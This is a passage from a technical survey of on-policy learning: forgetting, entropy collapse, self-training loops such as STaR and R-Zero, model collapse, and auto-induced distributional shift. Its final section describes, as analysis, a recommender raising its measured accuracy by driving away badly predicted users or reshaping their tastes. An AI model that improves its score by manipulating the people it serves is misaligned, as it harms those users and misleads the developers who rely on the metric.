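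The states a student reaches can matter more than the prompts it starts from. Fu and colleagues taught a 1.5-billion-parameter student on a single mathematics problem. After 300 steps it averaged 68.5% on three mathematics tests, compared with 69.8% for a student taught on about 17,000 problems. After 1,000 steps the scores were 68.4% and 72.1%.

To explain this, they sorted the states visited in full training into 200 groups, based on the teacher's internal representation of the text. Answers to the single problem reached 71.5% of the groups. Answers to 16 varied problems reached 98.9%, and training on those problems matched the results of full training. A group counts as reached after one visit, so these percentages don't measure how often the student practised in each group. Training on a problem the student never solved worked about as well as training on one it always solved, though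 neither problem would be useful in GRPO.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Training on a new task can damage a model's other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model with two kinds of reinforcement learning. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, when they trained it on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, or on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

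| Method | Gain on Countdown | Loss on other tasks | Gain on MMLU | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.5 | 36.4 | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| REINFORCE | 7.5 | −0.8 | 8.6 | −0.1 |
| GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |

REINFORCE, an older method without GRPO's advantage estimates, caused as little forgetting as GRPO, so those estimates can't be the reason forgetting was low. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most runs. The likely cause was therefore training on fresh data from the model itself. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, while collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it.

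*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. Many tasks have several equally good solutions, and a model that learns from its own successes tends to settle on one close to what it already does. Suppose a model is asked for any even digit and answers "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with 0.1 and "3" with 0.3. Keeping only its correct answers gives "4" about 86% of the time and "2" about 14%. The divergence from the original model is log(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. A dataset in which the answer is always "2" is equally correct, but training on it would move the model much further, to a divergence of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3.

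They tested this with a small network trained to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any digit of the right parity as a correct answer, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothes. The divergence between the old and new networks on the digits explained 96% of the variation in this forgetting. In language models, the figure was 71%.

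Reinforcement learning also differs from fine-tuning in using wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared on-policy and fixed data with and without them. Both on-policy methods caused less forgetting than both fixed-data methods. In the digit task, the researchers also calculated which correct labels would move the network least, and fine-tuning on those fixed labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On-policy data therefore seem to help by keeping the model close to where it started, which well-chosen fixed data can also do.

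Controlled experiments by Piskorz and colleagues cast doubt on how much the source of the data matters. Whoever wrote the training text, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. At the same learning rate, the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting than the student's. Nie's results fit this pattern, since gentle fine-tuning on fixed examples raised the GSM8K score to 51.2% and hardly affected the other tests.

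Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, which reduced forgetting, but fine-tuning then failed to reach the same score on the new task. The student models trained by Piskorz and colleagues reached their best scores at the lower rate, perhaps because a teacher's full probabilities carry more information per token than a written answer does.

These findings are compatible if forgetting depends mainly on how far training moves the model, since the learning rate and the choice of data both affect that distance. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, divergence from the original model didn't always predict forgetting, so distance is probably not the whole explanation.

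## How online reinforcement learning narrows its own data

An agent that trains on its own attempts tends to stay close to what it already does, which protects its old abilities but limits what it can find out. Its actions determine which results it sees, and those results change its policy, which determines what it tries next. Once the agent stops trying an action, it gets no new results from it and can't correct a wrong estimate of that action's value.

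Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option that always pays 0 and a gamble that pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. The gamble is better, since it brings in 0.2 per try on average. The agent gambles until its running total falls below zero, then takes the safe option for good. Let p be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.4 the agent loses its first gamble and quits at once. If it wins, its total has to fall by one twice before it quits, which has probability p². So

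p = 0.4 + 0.6p²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the right one is 2/3 because the total tends to rise, so some agents never fall below zero. Two thirds of agents therefore give up the better option. Most of them do so early, with 40% of all agents quitting after one try and almost 50% within three.

If the gamble wins only 40% of the time, every agent eventually drops it, after five tries on average. This rule keeps agents from sticking with a bad gamble, but it also often makes them drop a good one.

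### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. Denrell and March used the effect to explain why people and organisations avoid risky or new options, without assuming that they dislike risk. Slower or less precise learning weakens the effect, but makes a learner more likely to persist with a poor option. In the example, an agent that quits only when its total reaches −5 drops the good gamble 13% of the time instead of 67%, but takes 25 tries on average to drop the bad one.

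Most learning agents try an action that has done badly less often instead of ruling it out, and Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that this is enough to cause the bias. In one of his examples, payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected average of all its samples is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with a negative average. This happens because ten more samples shrink a lucky first average of +1 to about 0.17 on average, while one more sample shrinks an unlucky −1 only to about −0.67.

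The bias disappears as samples accumulate. It also depends on how the learner processes them. Ideal Bayesian learners, who account for sample size, are right on average. But if payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most of these learners still end up with estimates below that average.

### Committing too early

Large updates make the problem worse because a few early tries can then determine what the agent does later. Corrado and Hanna give an example of two equally likely actions worth 20 and 15. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per action, the step size is 0.1, and the update uses the raw values. Any positive value makes the action just taken more likely, so if the agent happens to try the worse action first, the better action's probability falls from 50% to 18%. The agent will then probably try the worse action again, which lowers the better action's probability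 further. If the average value is subtracted before the update, the same first try raises the better action's probability to 56%.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, credits Chung and colleagues (2021) with showing that the choice of the number to subtract can lead to such overcommitment and to a poor final policy. Suau also rewrites the advantage in a way that explains why it helps. If the agent can tell its states apart, then

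adv(s, a) = (1 − π(a|s)) × (q(s, a) − average value of the other actions)

where the average weights the other actions by their probabilities. The first factor shrinks as an action becomes more common, so a habit reinforces itself less and less. If the policy takes the worse action 90% of the time, that action has an advantage of −0.5 and the better one has +4.5.

In practice, the agent has to estimate these numbers from the actions it tries. If the agent takes the better action once in a thousand tries, a GRPO group of eight rollouts misses it 99.2% of the time, and the agent then learns nothing about that action.

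### The weight of early experience

An agent can also fail to learn from data that contain what it needs. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. They train more on early experience. If the buffer keeps everything and the agent samples from it at random, then over a million steps it uses an experience from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

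Nikishin and colleagues define the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. In an extreme case, they had an agent controlling a simulated four-legged runner collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then returned to normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps.

In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues updated an agent nine times per step, and it learned poorly. When they gave its buffer to a fresh agent with the same design, the fresh agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent's experience was therefore good enough, but its network could no longer learn from it. In a pole-balancing task, another agent made no progress, although about 2% of its stored attempts had reached the goal.

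Their remedy was to reset the network's last layers, or sometimes the whole network, at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. On simulated control tasks, this raised one method's average score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762 (averages exclude the best and worst quarters of runs). The benefit grew with the number of updates per step. Performance dropped briefly after each reset. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful.

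Later work found limits to resetting. In a small experiment in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025), an agent still overfitted its early data after several resets, because those data were still in the buffer. The paper's method therefore also reduces the influence of old experience. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents lose most of their ability to learn from new data very early in training, especially when their observations are noisy. Frequent resets may therefore be most useful at the start of training.

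Old experience can also become irrelevant. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2023) found that, in simulated running and hopping tasks, policies from different stages of training had little overlap in their states and actions. A network trained on all past data to predict the environment did worse on the current policy's data than on the older data.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use "primacy bias" to mean the lasting influence of a language model's earliest experience, the text it learned from before reinforcement learning began. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured the share of test problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training on easy problems lowered this share by 1.8 to 4.7 points on all three tests, while training on hard problems changed it by −0.9 to +1.1 points.

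Much longer training on the hard problems lowered the overall share of problems solved, because the model forgot easier ones. But the model solved steadily more of the problems that the original model had never solved. Whether its range seems to shrink or grow therefore depends on the mix of problems in the test. In a small image-classification experiment, reinforcement learning reduced the range of a pretrained network but not of one that started from random weights, so the narrowing doesn't come from reinforcement learning alone.

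### Entropy in language models

Researchers usually track the narrowing of a language model by its entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. In one state, it is

H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. Reported entropy is normally an average over the model's own answers, so it can fall either because the model has become more certain in the same states or because it now reaches states where it was already certain.

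In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues applied three reinforcement learning methods to eleven models. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. A simple formula described the relation between entropy and the test score R:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

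Here a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. After fitting them to the first 36 updates, Cui and colleagues predicted the scores over the next 200 updates with a typical error of about 1%. The formula also implies a maximum score of b − a, reached when entropy is zero. If entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the model has made 87% of the gain that was available at 0.6.

Entropy falls when training makes likely tokens even more likely. Rewarding a token that had a probability of 90% concentrates the policy further, while rewarding one that had a probability of 1% spreads it out. The first case is far more common because a model rarely samples unlikely tokens.

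Cui and colleagues tested two remedies aimed at the tokens that contribute most to this effect. Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes in their probabilities. They also tried an existing method, Clip-higher, which raises GRPO's upper limit on a token's probability ratio. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token at 1% loses its incentive to grow once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% can grow all the way to 100%. These are the average scores on seven mathematics tests:

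| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The two new methods helped the larger model more. But *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) criticises the estimate of entropy change behind these methods for treating different states as equivalent.

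Part of the narrowing may come from the upper limit on the probability ratio, regardless of which answers are better. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) analyses training with random rewards, which carry no information about the answers. Under the paper's assumptions, the upper limit still lowers entropy, while the lower limit raises it.

A model can also improve without losing entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, rewarded entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then returned to that level and stayed near it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without this reward, whose entropy collapsed and whose accuracy soon levelled off. The formula from Cui and colleagues therefore seems to describe what happens when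 nobody intervenes, and its ceiling is not a general limit on reinforcement learning.

Entropy is also a poor guide to performance. Across Jin and colleagues' training runs, its rank correlation with average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.09 on a broader mathematics test and −0.89 on a programming test. Less varied training problems generally led to lower entropy, yet a model trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on 17,000. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

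The same paper describes a real collapse in a model trained with Clip-Cov. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every attempt failed, so most groups of rollouts had no differences in reward to learn from. The model could therefore learn almost nothing from its own data that would help it recover, and the entropy remedy rarely took effect in such states.

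### How acting corrects an overestimate

The same loop corrects overestimates very well. If an agent overestimates an action, it takes that action, gets a disappointing result and lowers its estimate. This is why every agent in the earlier example eventually dropped the bad gamble. Kumar and colleagues (2020) called this process corrective feedback. The loop doesn't correct underestimates in this way, so the agent has to explore by trying actions it currently thinks are worse.

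An agent that learns from someone else's data lacks this feedback. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much that matters. They based their test on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who linked two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only the kitten in control developed normal vision.

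Ostrovski and colleagues trained two agents that had the same kind of network but different random starting weights. Each agent estimated the value of every action and normally took the one with the highest estimate. The active agent played Atari games. The passive agent trained on the same batches of the active agent's experience, in the same order, and played only during tests.

The passive agent mostly failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games, even in states from the shared data. Their value estimates tended to agree for the actions the active agent usually took, but much less for the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the errors grew with training.

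### Why the passive agent fails

These agents update their value estimate for the current state using their estimate for the next one, so an early error could spread. To check this, Ostrovski and colleagues had the passive agent use the active agent's estimates in its updates. The excessive values disappeared, but most of the gap in performance remained.

The range of actions in the data mattered more. The more often the active agent took random actions, the closer the passive agent came to its score. Making the game less predictable by sometimes repeating the previous action had little effect, presumably because it didn't widen the range of actions in each state. A larger replay buffer slowed the passive agent's decline but mostly didn't prevent it, and more updates on the same data made the decline worse.

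In another version, both agents played and stored their experience, and the second agent trained on a mixture of the two. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the mixture came from the second agent's own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

The starting weights can't explain the failure. In a further experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent normally and then made an exact copy. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the original's data. The copy started with the same policy as the original, so its training was on-policy at first. Its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

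For example, suppose that in one state the best action is worth 10 and another is worth 8, and the copy estimates both correctly. The original hardly ever takes the second action, so the data seldom include it. The copy's network shares many weights across actions, so updates on common cases can raise its estimate for the second action to 11. If the copy were collecting its own data, it would then take that action, get 8 and correct the estimate. Here it learns from the original's data, which still contain mostly the first action, so the error remains.

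Other results fit this explanation. When the copy learned only to predict the returns that followed the recorded actions, its predictions for those actions improved, but its play still collapsed. In the experiment with separate starting weights, the gap disappeared when the passive agent shared all but the last layer of its network with the active one. The gap also shrank greatly, and in some games closed, when the passive agent learned to reproduce the active agent's values for every action, including those the active agent didn't take.

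Fixed data doesn't always lead to this failure. Ostrovski and colleagues note that Agarwal and colleagues (2020) got good results on Atari using data from an entire training run, 200 million steps instead of a buffer of one million. Imitation is also easier, because the learner only has to copy the recorded action and doesn't need to know the value of the other actions, so the guarantees by Foster and colleagues for learning from fixed demonstrations are compatible with the failure described here.

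If two agents train on the same states, actions and rewards, differences in training data can't explain differences in their scores. The agents may still choose differently, because the data may hardly constrain their estimates of untried actions. When the agents then act for themselves, differences in those estimates can lead them to different states.

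## How repeated self-training shifts its own data

Self-training works in larger batches than online reinforcement learning. A model answers a set of problems, a filter keeps the good answers, and fine-tuning on those answers produces the model for the next round. Because the training data comes from what the model already gets right, it can drift towards the model's strengths.

### One round, step by step

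Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, were among the first to build such a loop for language models. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. One round goes like this:

1. The current model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every problem in a fixed set with known answers.
2. The program keeps only the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. On the problems it got wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint. The program keeps the attempts that now succeed and deletes the hint.
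4. The developers fine-tune the original model, not the latest one, on everything the program kept. This limits overfitting.
5. The new model starts the next round.

STaR uses hints because the model learns nothing from problems it fails to answer correctly. Without them, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

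In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) scaled up the loop with Google's PaLM 2 models and called their version ReST-EM. They dropped the hints, which in early trials had produced many solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems. After three rounds it solved 41.9% of the test problems, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions. On a programming dataset about a third of the size, the second round lowered the test score, although the training score kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, so a rising training score can be misleading even on fixed tasks.

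More recent work also uses self-training to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) first tried STaR on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 11.1% to 13.0% with one attempt per problem but stayed at 46.3% with 64 attempts. The model had become more reliable without solving a wider range of problems.

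They then had the original model solve each training question in up to 64 different ways, such as working backwards or splitting the problem into parts. Fine-tuning on these varied solutions before reinforcement learning gave final 64-attempt scores 2.3 to 6.6 points higher than reinforcement learning alone.

### How selection changes the mix

Suppose a model faces two equally common types of task and solves 90% of the easy type and 10% of the hard type. Its overall success rate is 50%. If the filter keeps every correct answer, 90% of the kept answers come from easy tasks.

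If the next round's tasks come in the same proportions as the kept answers, the success rate becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and after another round of selection it is 0.89. The model's skill at each type of task hasn't changed, so the whole rise is a situation effect, or pure selection in terms of the Price equation.

A fixed task set prevents this false gain. If half the problems are hard in every round, an unchanged model scores 0.50 every time. But the training data still tilt toward the easy problems, which supply 90% of the kept answers. With eight attempts per problem, an easy problem yields 7.2 correct answers on average and a hard one 0.8. All eight attempts fail on 43% of the hard problems.

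In a real network, all problems share the same weights, and most of each update comes from answers to easy problems. This tilt would matter less if the model could learn each problem separately, because every kept answer is correct and a few might be enough to learn from.

*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in four language models. The models' scores on school mathematics stopped improving after about three rounds. Adding a reference solution for each problem the model had failed to solve raised the scores, which suggests the missing hard examples were part of the cause.

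Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, measured the shift toward easy problems in a model that solves mathematics problems with images. Their original dataset was balanced over five levels of difficulty, but in the data the model generated, the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the answers and the hardest almost none. The loop also changed how the model approached hard problems, since over five rounds its answers to the hardest ones shrank by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens, and ended up shorter than its answers to the easy ones.

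Guo and colleagues tried four ways of rebalancing the data. The middle column below shows each method applied to the example with two task types and eight attempts per problem. The last column gives each method's average score on three tests after five rounds, also with eight attempts. The untrained model scored 31.2.

| Method | Share of hard answers in the example | Average score in the experiment |
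|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct answer | 10% | 41.0 |
| Keep at most four correct answers per problem | 17% | 41.8 |
| Repeat correct answers until each solved problem has eight | 36% | 42.8 |
| Make one extra attempt for every failed one | 16% | 42.5 |
| Make extra attempts from partway through a correct solution | depends on how much the partial solution helps | 42.3 |

All four methods helped a little, and repeating answers did best in this comparison, but none of them can help with a problem the model has never solved. ReST-EM had already capped correct solutions at ten per problem for the same reason these methods were used. *DART-Math* (2024) goes further and keeps sampling until each problem has a set number of correct answers, and one version sets higher targets for harder problems. This takes many attempts, for example an average of 80 to get eight correct answers at a 10% success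 rate.

A model eventually stops learning from a fixed set of problems, even a balanced one. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a geospatial reasoning system improved from 63.2% to 71.3% between the first and sixth rounds of training on fixed data, by which point it had nearly levelled off. When the data pool doubled at each stage, the system kept improving. New tasks can therefore prolong the gains from self-training, and some systems write these tasks themselves.

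### Rewarding a model for writing tasks

Systems that write their own tasks need a reward for proposing tasks as well as for solving them. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a proposer rewarded only when the solver fails drifts towards unsolvable noise, and one rewarded only when the solver succeeds drifts towards trivial tasks.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a single model in both roles. It proposes small programming tasks, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that gives a certain output. A Python interpreter checks that each task works and whether the solver's answer is right. Apart from penalties for badly formatted answers, the solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

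1 − p̂, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds

A task solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one solved four times gets 0.5. But the solver often fails all eight attempts at a very hard task, and then the reward is zero. With eight attempts, the expected reward is highest for tasks that the solver gets right about 26% of the time.

A model with 7 billion parameters, trained only on programming tasks it wrote itself, improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on fixed tests of programming and mathematics. In a similar model, training the proposer, which writes the tasks, contributed little. Rewarding only the solver lowered the final score by 1.4 points, while not showing the proposer earlier tasks as examples lowered it by 3.0.

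R-Zero, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, has no interpreter to check answers. Like *Explorer-Zero*, it trains a proposer and a solver in turn. The solver answers each proposed mathematics question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is now the share of answers that match this label, the proposer earns

1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − (share of the batch with similar wording)

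or zero if this is negative. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions where three to seven of its ten answers agreed, and earns 1 for each new answer that matches the label.

### Why scores on self-made tasks can't be compared

The questions get harder as the solver improves, so its success rate on the latest ones may stay the same or fall even as its ability grows. Comparing solvers from different rounds requires testing them on the same questions.

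Huang and colleagues did this with 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. They took the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as correct. The table gives each solver's accuracy and, in the last column, the share of R-Zero's own labels that were right:

| Questions from | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 2 | Solver after round 3 | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% | 79.0% |
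| Round 2 | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| Round 3 | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 63.0% |

The solver's accuracy on the current round's questions fell from 59.0% to 51.5% and then 50.5%. Over the same rounds, its average score on seven fixed mathematics tests rose slightly, from 48.1 to 48.4 and then 49.1. The model had averaged 42.6 on those tests before any self-training.

The table also has the four scores needed to break down the change in accuracy from the first round to the third. The new questions lowered accuracy by 12 points, the new solver raised it by 2, and their interaction added 1.5, for a total change of −8.5 points. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so only the effect of the new questions is clearly larger than noise.

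The average on the fixed tests fell to 46.5 in the fourth round. Two smaller models peaked earlier. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for longer. On their version of the tests, the same base model started at 46.2, peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 34.6 after ten.

### What went wrong in R-Zero

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, examine samples of R-Zero's questions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, where the rest had missing conditions, contradictions or unclear definitions. Some of the later questions, which Huang and colleagues had concluded were harder, may have had no correct answer.

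The filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid. This is probably because a solver tends to give the same answer each time to a clear question it can answer, so the filter discards the question as too easy. The solver's answers to an ambiguous question vary, which puts the question in the range that the filter keeps.

To test whether invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained the base model on two sets of 1,273 questions. One set included 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired in the other. The final score was 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones, so the invalid questions were at least part of the problem.

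The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero's penalty compares wording, so the proposer could avoid much of it by rephrasing a question or changing the numbers. The penalty counted questions of the most common type as 22 separate groups.

Majority voting doesn't always make labels less accurate over time. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labelled questions from a given pool, and its labels became more accurate over three rounds. R-Zero's solver improved on fixed tests while its labels got worse, so the change in questions is the more likely cause of the decline. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in VisPlay, a system that writes questions about images, where label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

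### Keeping the tasks useful

Li and colleagues propose a repaired system, R-Quest, which first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions. The proposer then loses reward if the solver labels a question invalid in more than half of its attempts. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the proposer gets no reward if any of them is essentially the same task.

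R-Quest scored 51.9 after ten rounds, 17.3 points above R-Zero. Removing the validity check again made the score collapse in the later rounds, while removing the novelty check led to a milder decline. Doubling the number of comparisons made the questions more varied but lowered the scores, perhaps because learning sometimes requires harder versions of a familiar task.

Other successors also use an outside check or reference. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer a few human-written examples and trains the solver on both human and self-made tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer when its programming tasks push the solver's weights in the same direction as training on a fixed set of outside problems would. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a verifier to check the proposed problems, and its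 solver beat R-Zero's best round by 11.7 to 20.3 points on three tests of integration.

Not every system has declined. The model in *MM-Zero* (2026), which practises on self-made visual tasks, scored 50.7% on outside tests before training, 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. But R-Zero was also still improving after three rounds, so a short run can't rule out a later collapse.

### The dispute over model collapse

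Researchers studied the effects of training models on earlier models' output long before R-Zero. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance as successive generations of models train on more and more synthetic data. The best-known evidence is from Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who found, according to *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), that models trained repeatedly on synthetic data lose quality and variety and gradually forget the original distribution.

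Suppose 1% of human sentences contain a certain word, and the first model trains on 100 human sentences chosen at random. The chance that none of them contains the word is 37%. Suppose also that each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly and writes 100 sentences to train the next model. Once a training set lacks the word, no later model can use it. By the tenth training set, the word has disappeared in about 84% of cases, even though every model learned the frequencies in its data without error.

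Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the loss depends on discarding the old data. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), accumulating real data alongside synthetic data prevents the recursive decline. Suppose every model in the example trains on the original 100 sentences plus everything earlier models have written. If the word was in the original sample, it stays in the pool, so the chance of losing it remains 37%. Only new human text can bring back a word the first sample missed.

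The two results are compatible because the damage accumulates when each generation's output replaces the earlier data, while the reply covers the case where new output is added to the original data. Neither result relies on a filter that removes bad output.

Later work disputes how much protection the original data give. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. A third result requires real data to remain a non-negligible share of the training set. Plain accumulation eventually violates that condition. If every generation adds as much text as the original sample contained, human text makes up only a tenth of the tenth training set.

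Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Suppose a tenth of the training data always comes from a model that uses the word in 0.5% of its sentences, instead of the 1% found in human text. A new model trained on this mixture will use the word in 0.95% of its sentences. This error doesn't grow from one generation to the next, but more data of the same kind won't remove it. Someone who defines collapse as endless decline would see none here, while someone who compares the model with one trained only on human text would see a lasting loss.

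### What a filter adds

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) points out that the earlier theories assume nobody filters the synthetic data. Self-training does filter it, and a filter can add information that the model lacks, as when a program checks answers against a list of correct ones. In the simple statistical model that the paper analyses, the benefit of filtering depends on the amount of synthetic data, how biased the filter is and how strictly it selects.

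Repeated self-training can narrow the data even when the selection is reliable. *SynthSentry* cites a proof that repeated training on outputs people prefer optimises for their preferences, provided the selection is reliable. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and people prefer A 60% of the time. If the model writes two answers at random, people pick one, and the next model learns from the picks, A's share rises from 50% to 55% after one round and 89% after ten. People get more of what they prefer, but B's share falls to 11% although four in ten people would have chosen it. The prompt is fixed and only the model's choices change, as in the loss of entropy in online reinforcement learning.

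These results suggest that several of ReST-EM's protections are useful. It uses the same human-written problems in every round, checks answers against known solutions or tests, and restarts fine-tuning from the original model. Its main risks are overfitting and training data skewed towards easy problems.

R-Zero is closer to the conditions for collapse. It replaces its questions every round, and both its labels and its filter come from the solver. The comparison is loose, because theories of collapse mostly describe models that imitate their data, while R-Zero's solver learns from reward. R-Quest calls its method self-evolution, but its solver learned to recognise invalid questions from data labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of that data is reused in every round. R-Quest's ten stable rounds therefore don't show that a loop can keep improving without outside information.

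## When a system improves its score by changing its inputs

R-Zero's questions changed because its developers had built a proposer to write them. A system can also change inputs that its developers expected to come from outside it. A recommender system can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, but its accuracy also rises if users whose clicks it predicts badly stop using it.

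*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a recommender can change the mix of people who use it, or change what its existing users like.

The two changes look different in the decomposition. Suppose a recommender predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for half its users and 50% for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If the second half leave, accuracy rises to 90%, and the gain correctly appears as a situation effect in a table whose states are types of user. If they stay but their tastes become more predictable, accuracy for their type rises although the recommender acts as before. This gain wrongly appears as a choice effect because the table doesn't record the change in their tastes.

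### What stays fixed

The can-collecting robot also changed its situations, but its battery worked as before, so restoring the old policy would have brought back the old results. A new recommender, by contrast, starts with users whom the previous one has already changed.

This difference depends on what we count as part of the state. If the state includes every user's tastes and loyalty, a change in the audience is an ordinary move between states in a larger environment. Krueger and colleagues' definition is broad enough to cover reinforcement learning in general, where moving to better states is usually the goal. The term is most useful when the designers treat the inputs as given.

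*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler kind of feedback, in which predictions influence what they predict. For every model θ, a fixed rule gives the distribution of data, D(θ), that results from using the model. The basic version has no memory, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out. The world reacts to each model as if it were the first one, so this version can't describe users whose tastes have built up over years of recommendations.

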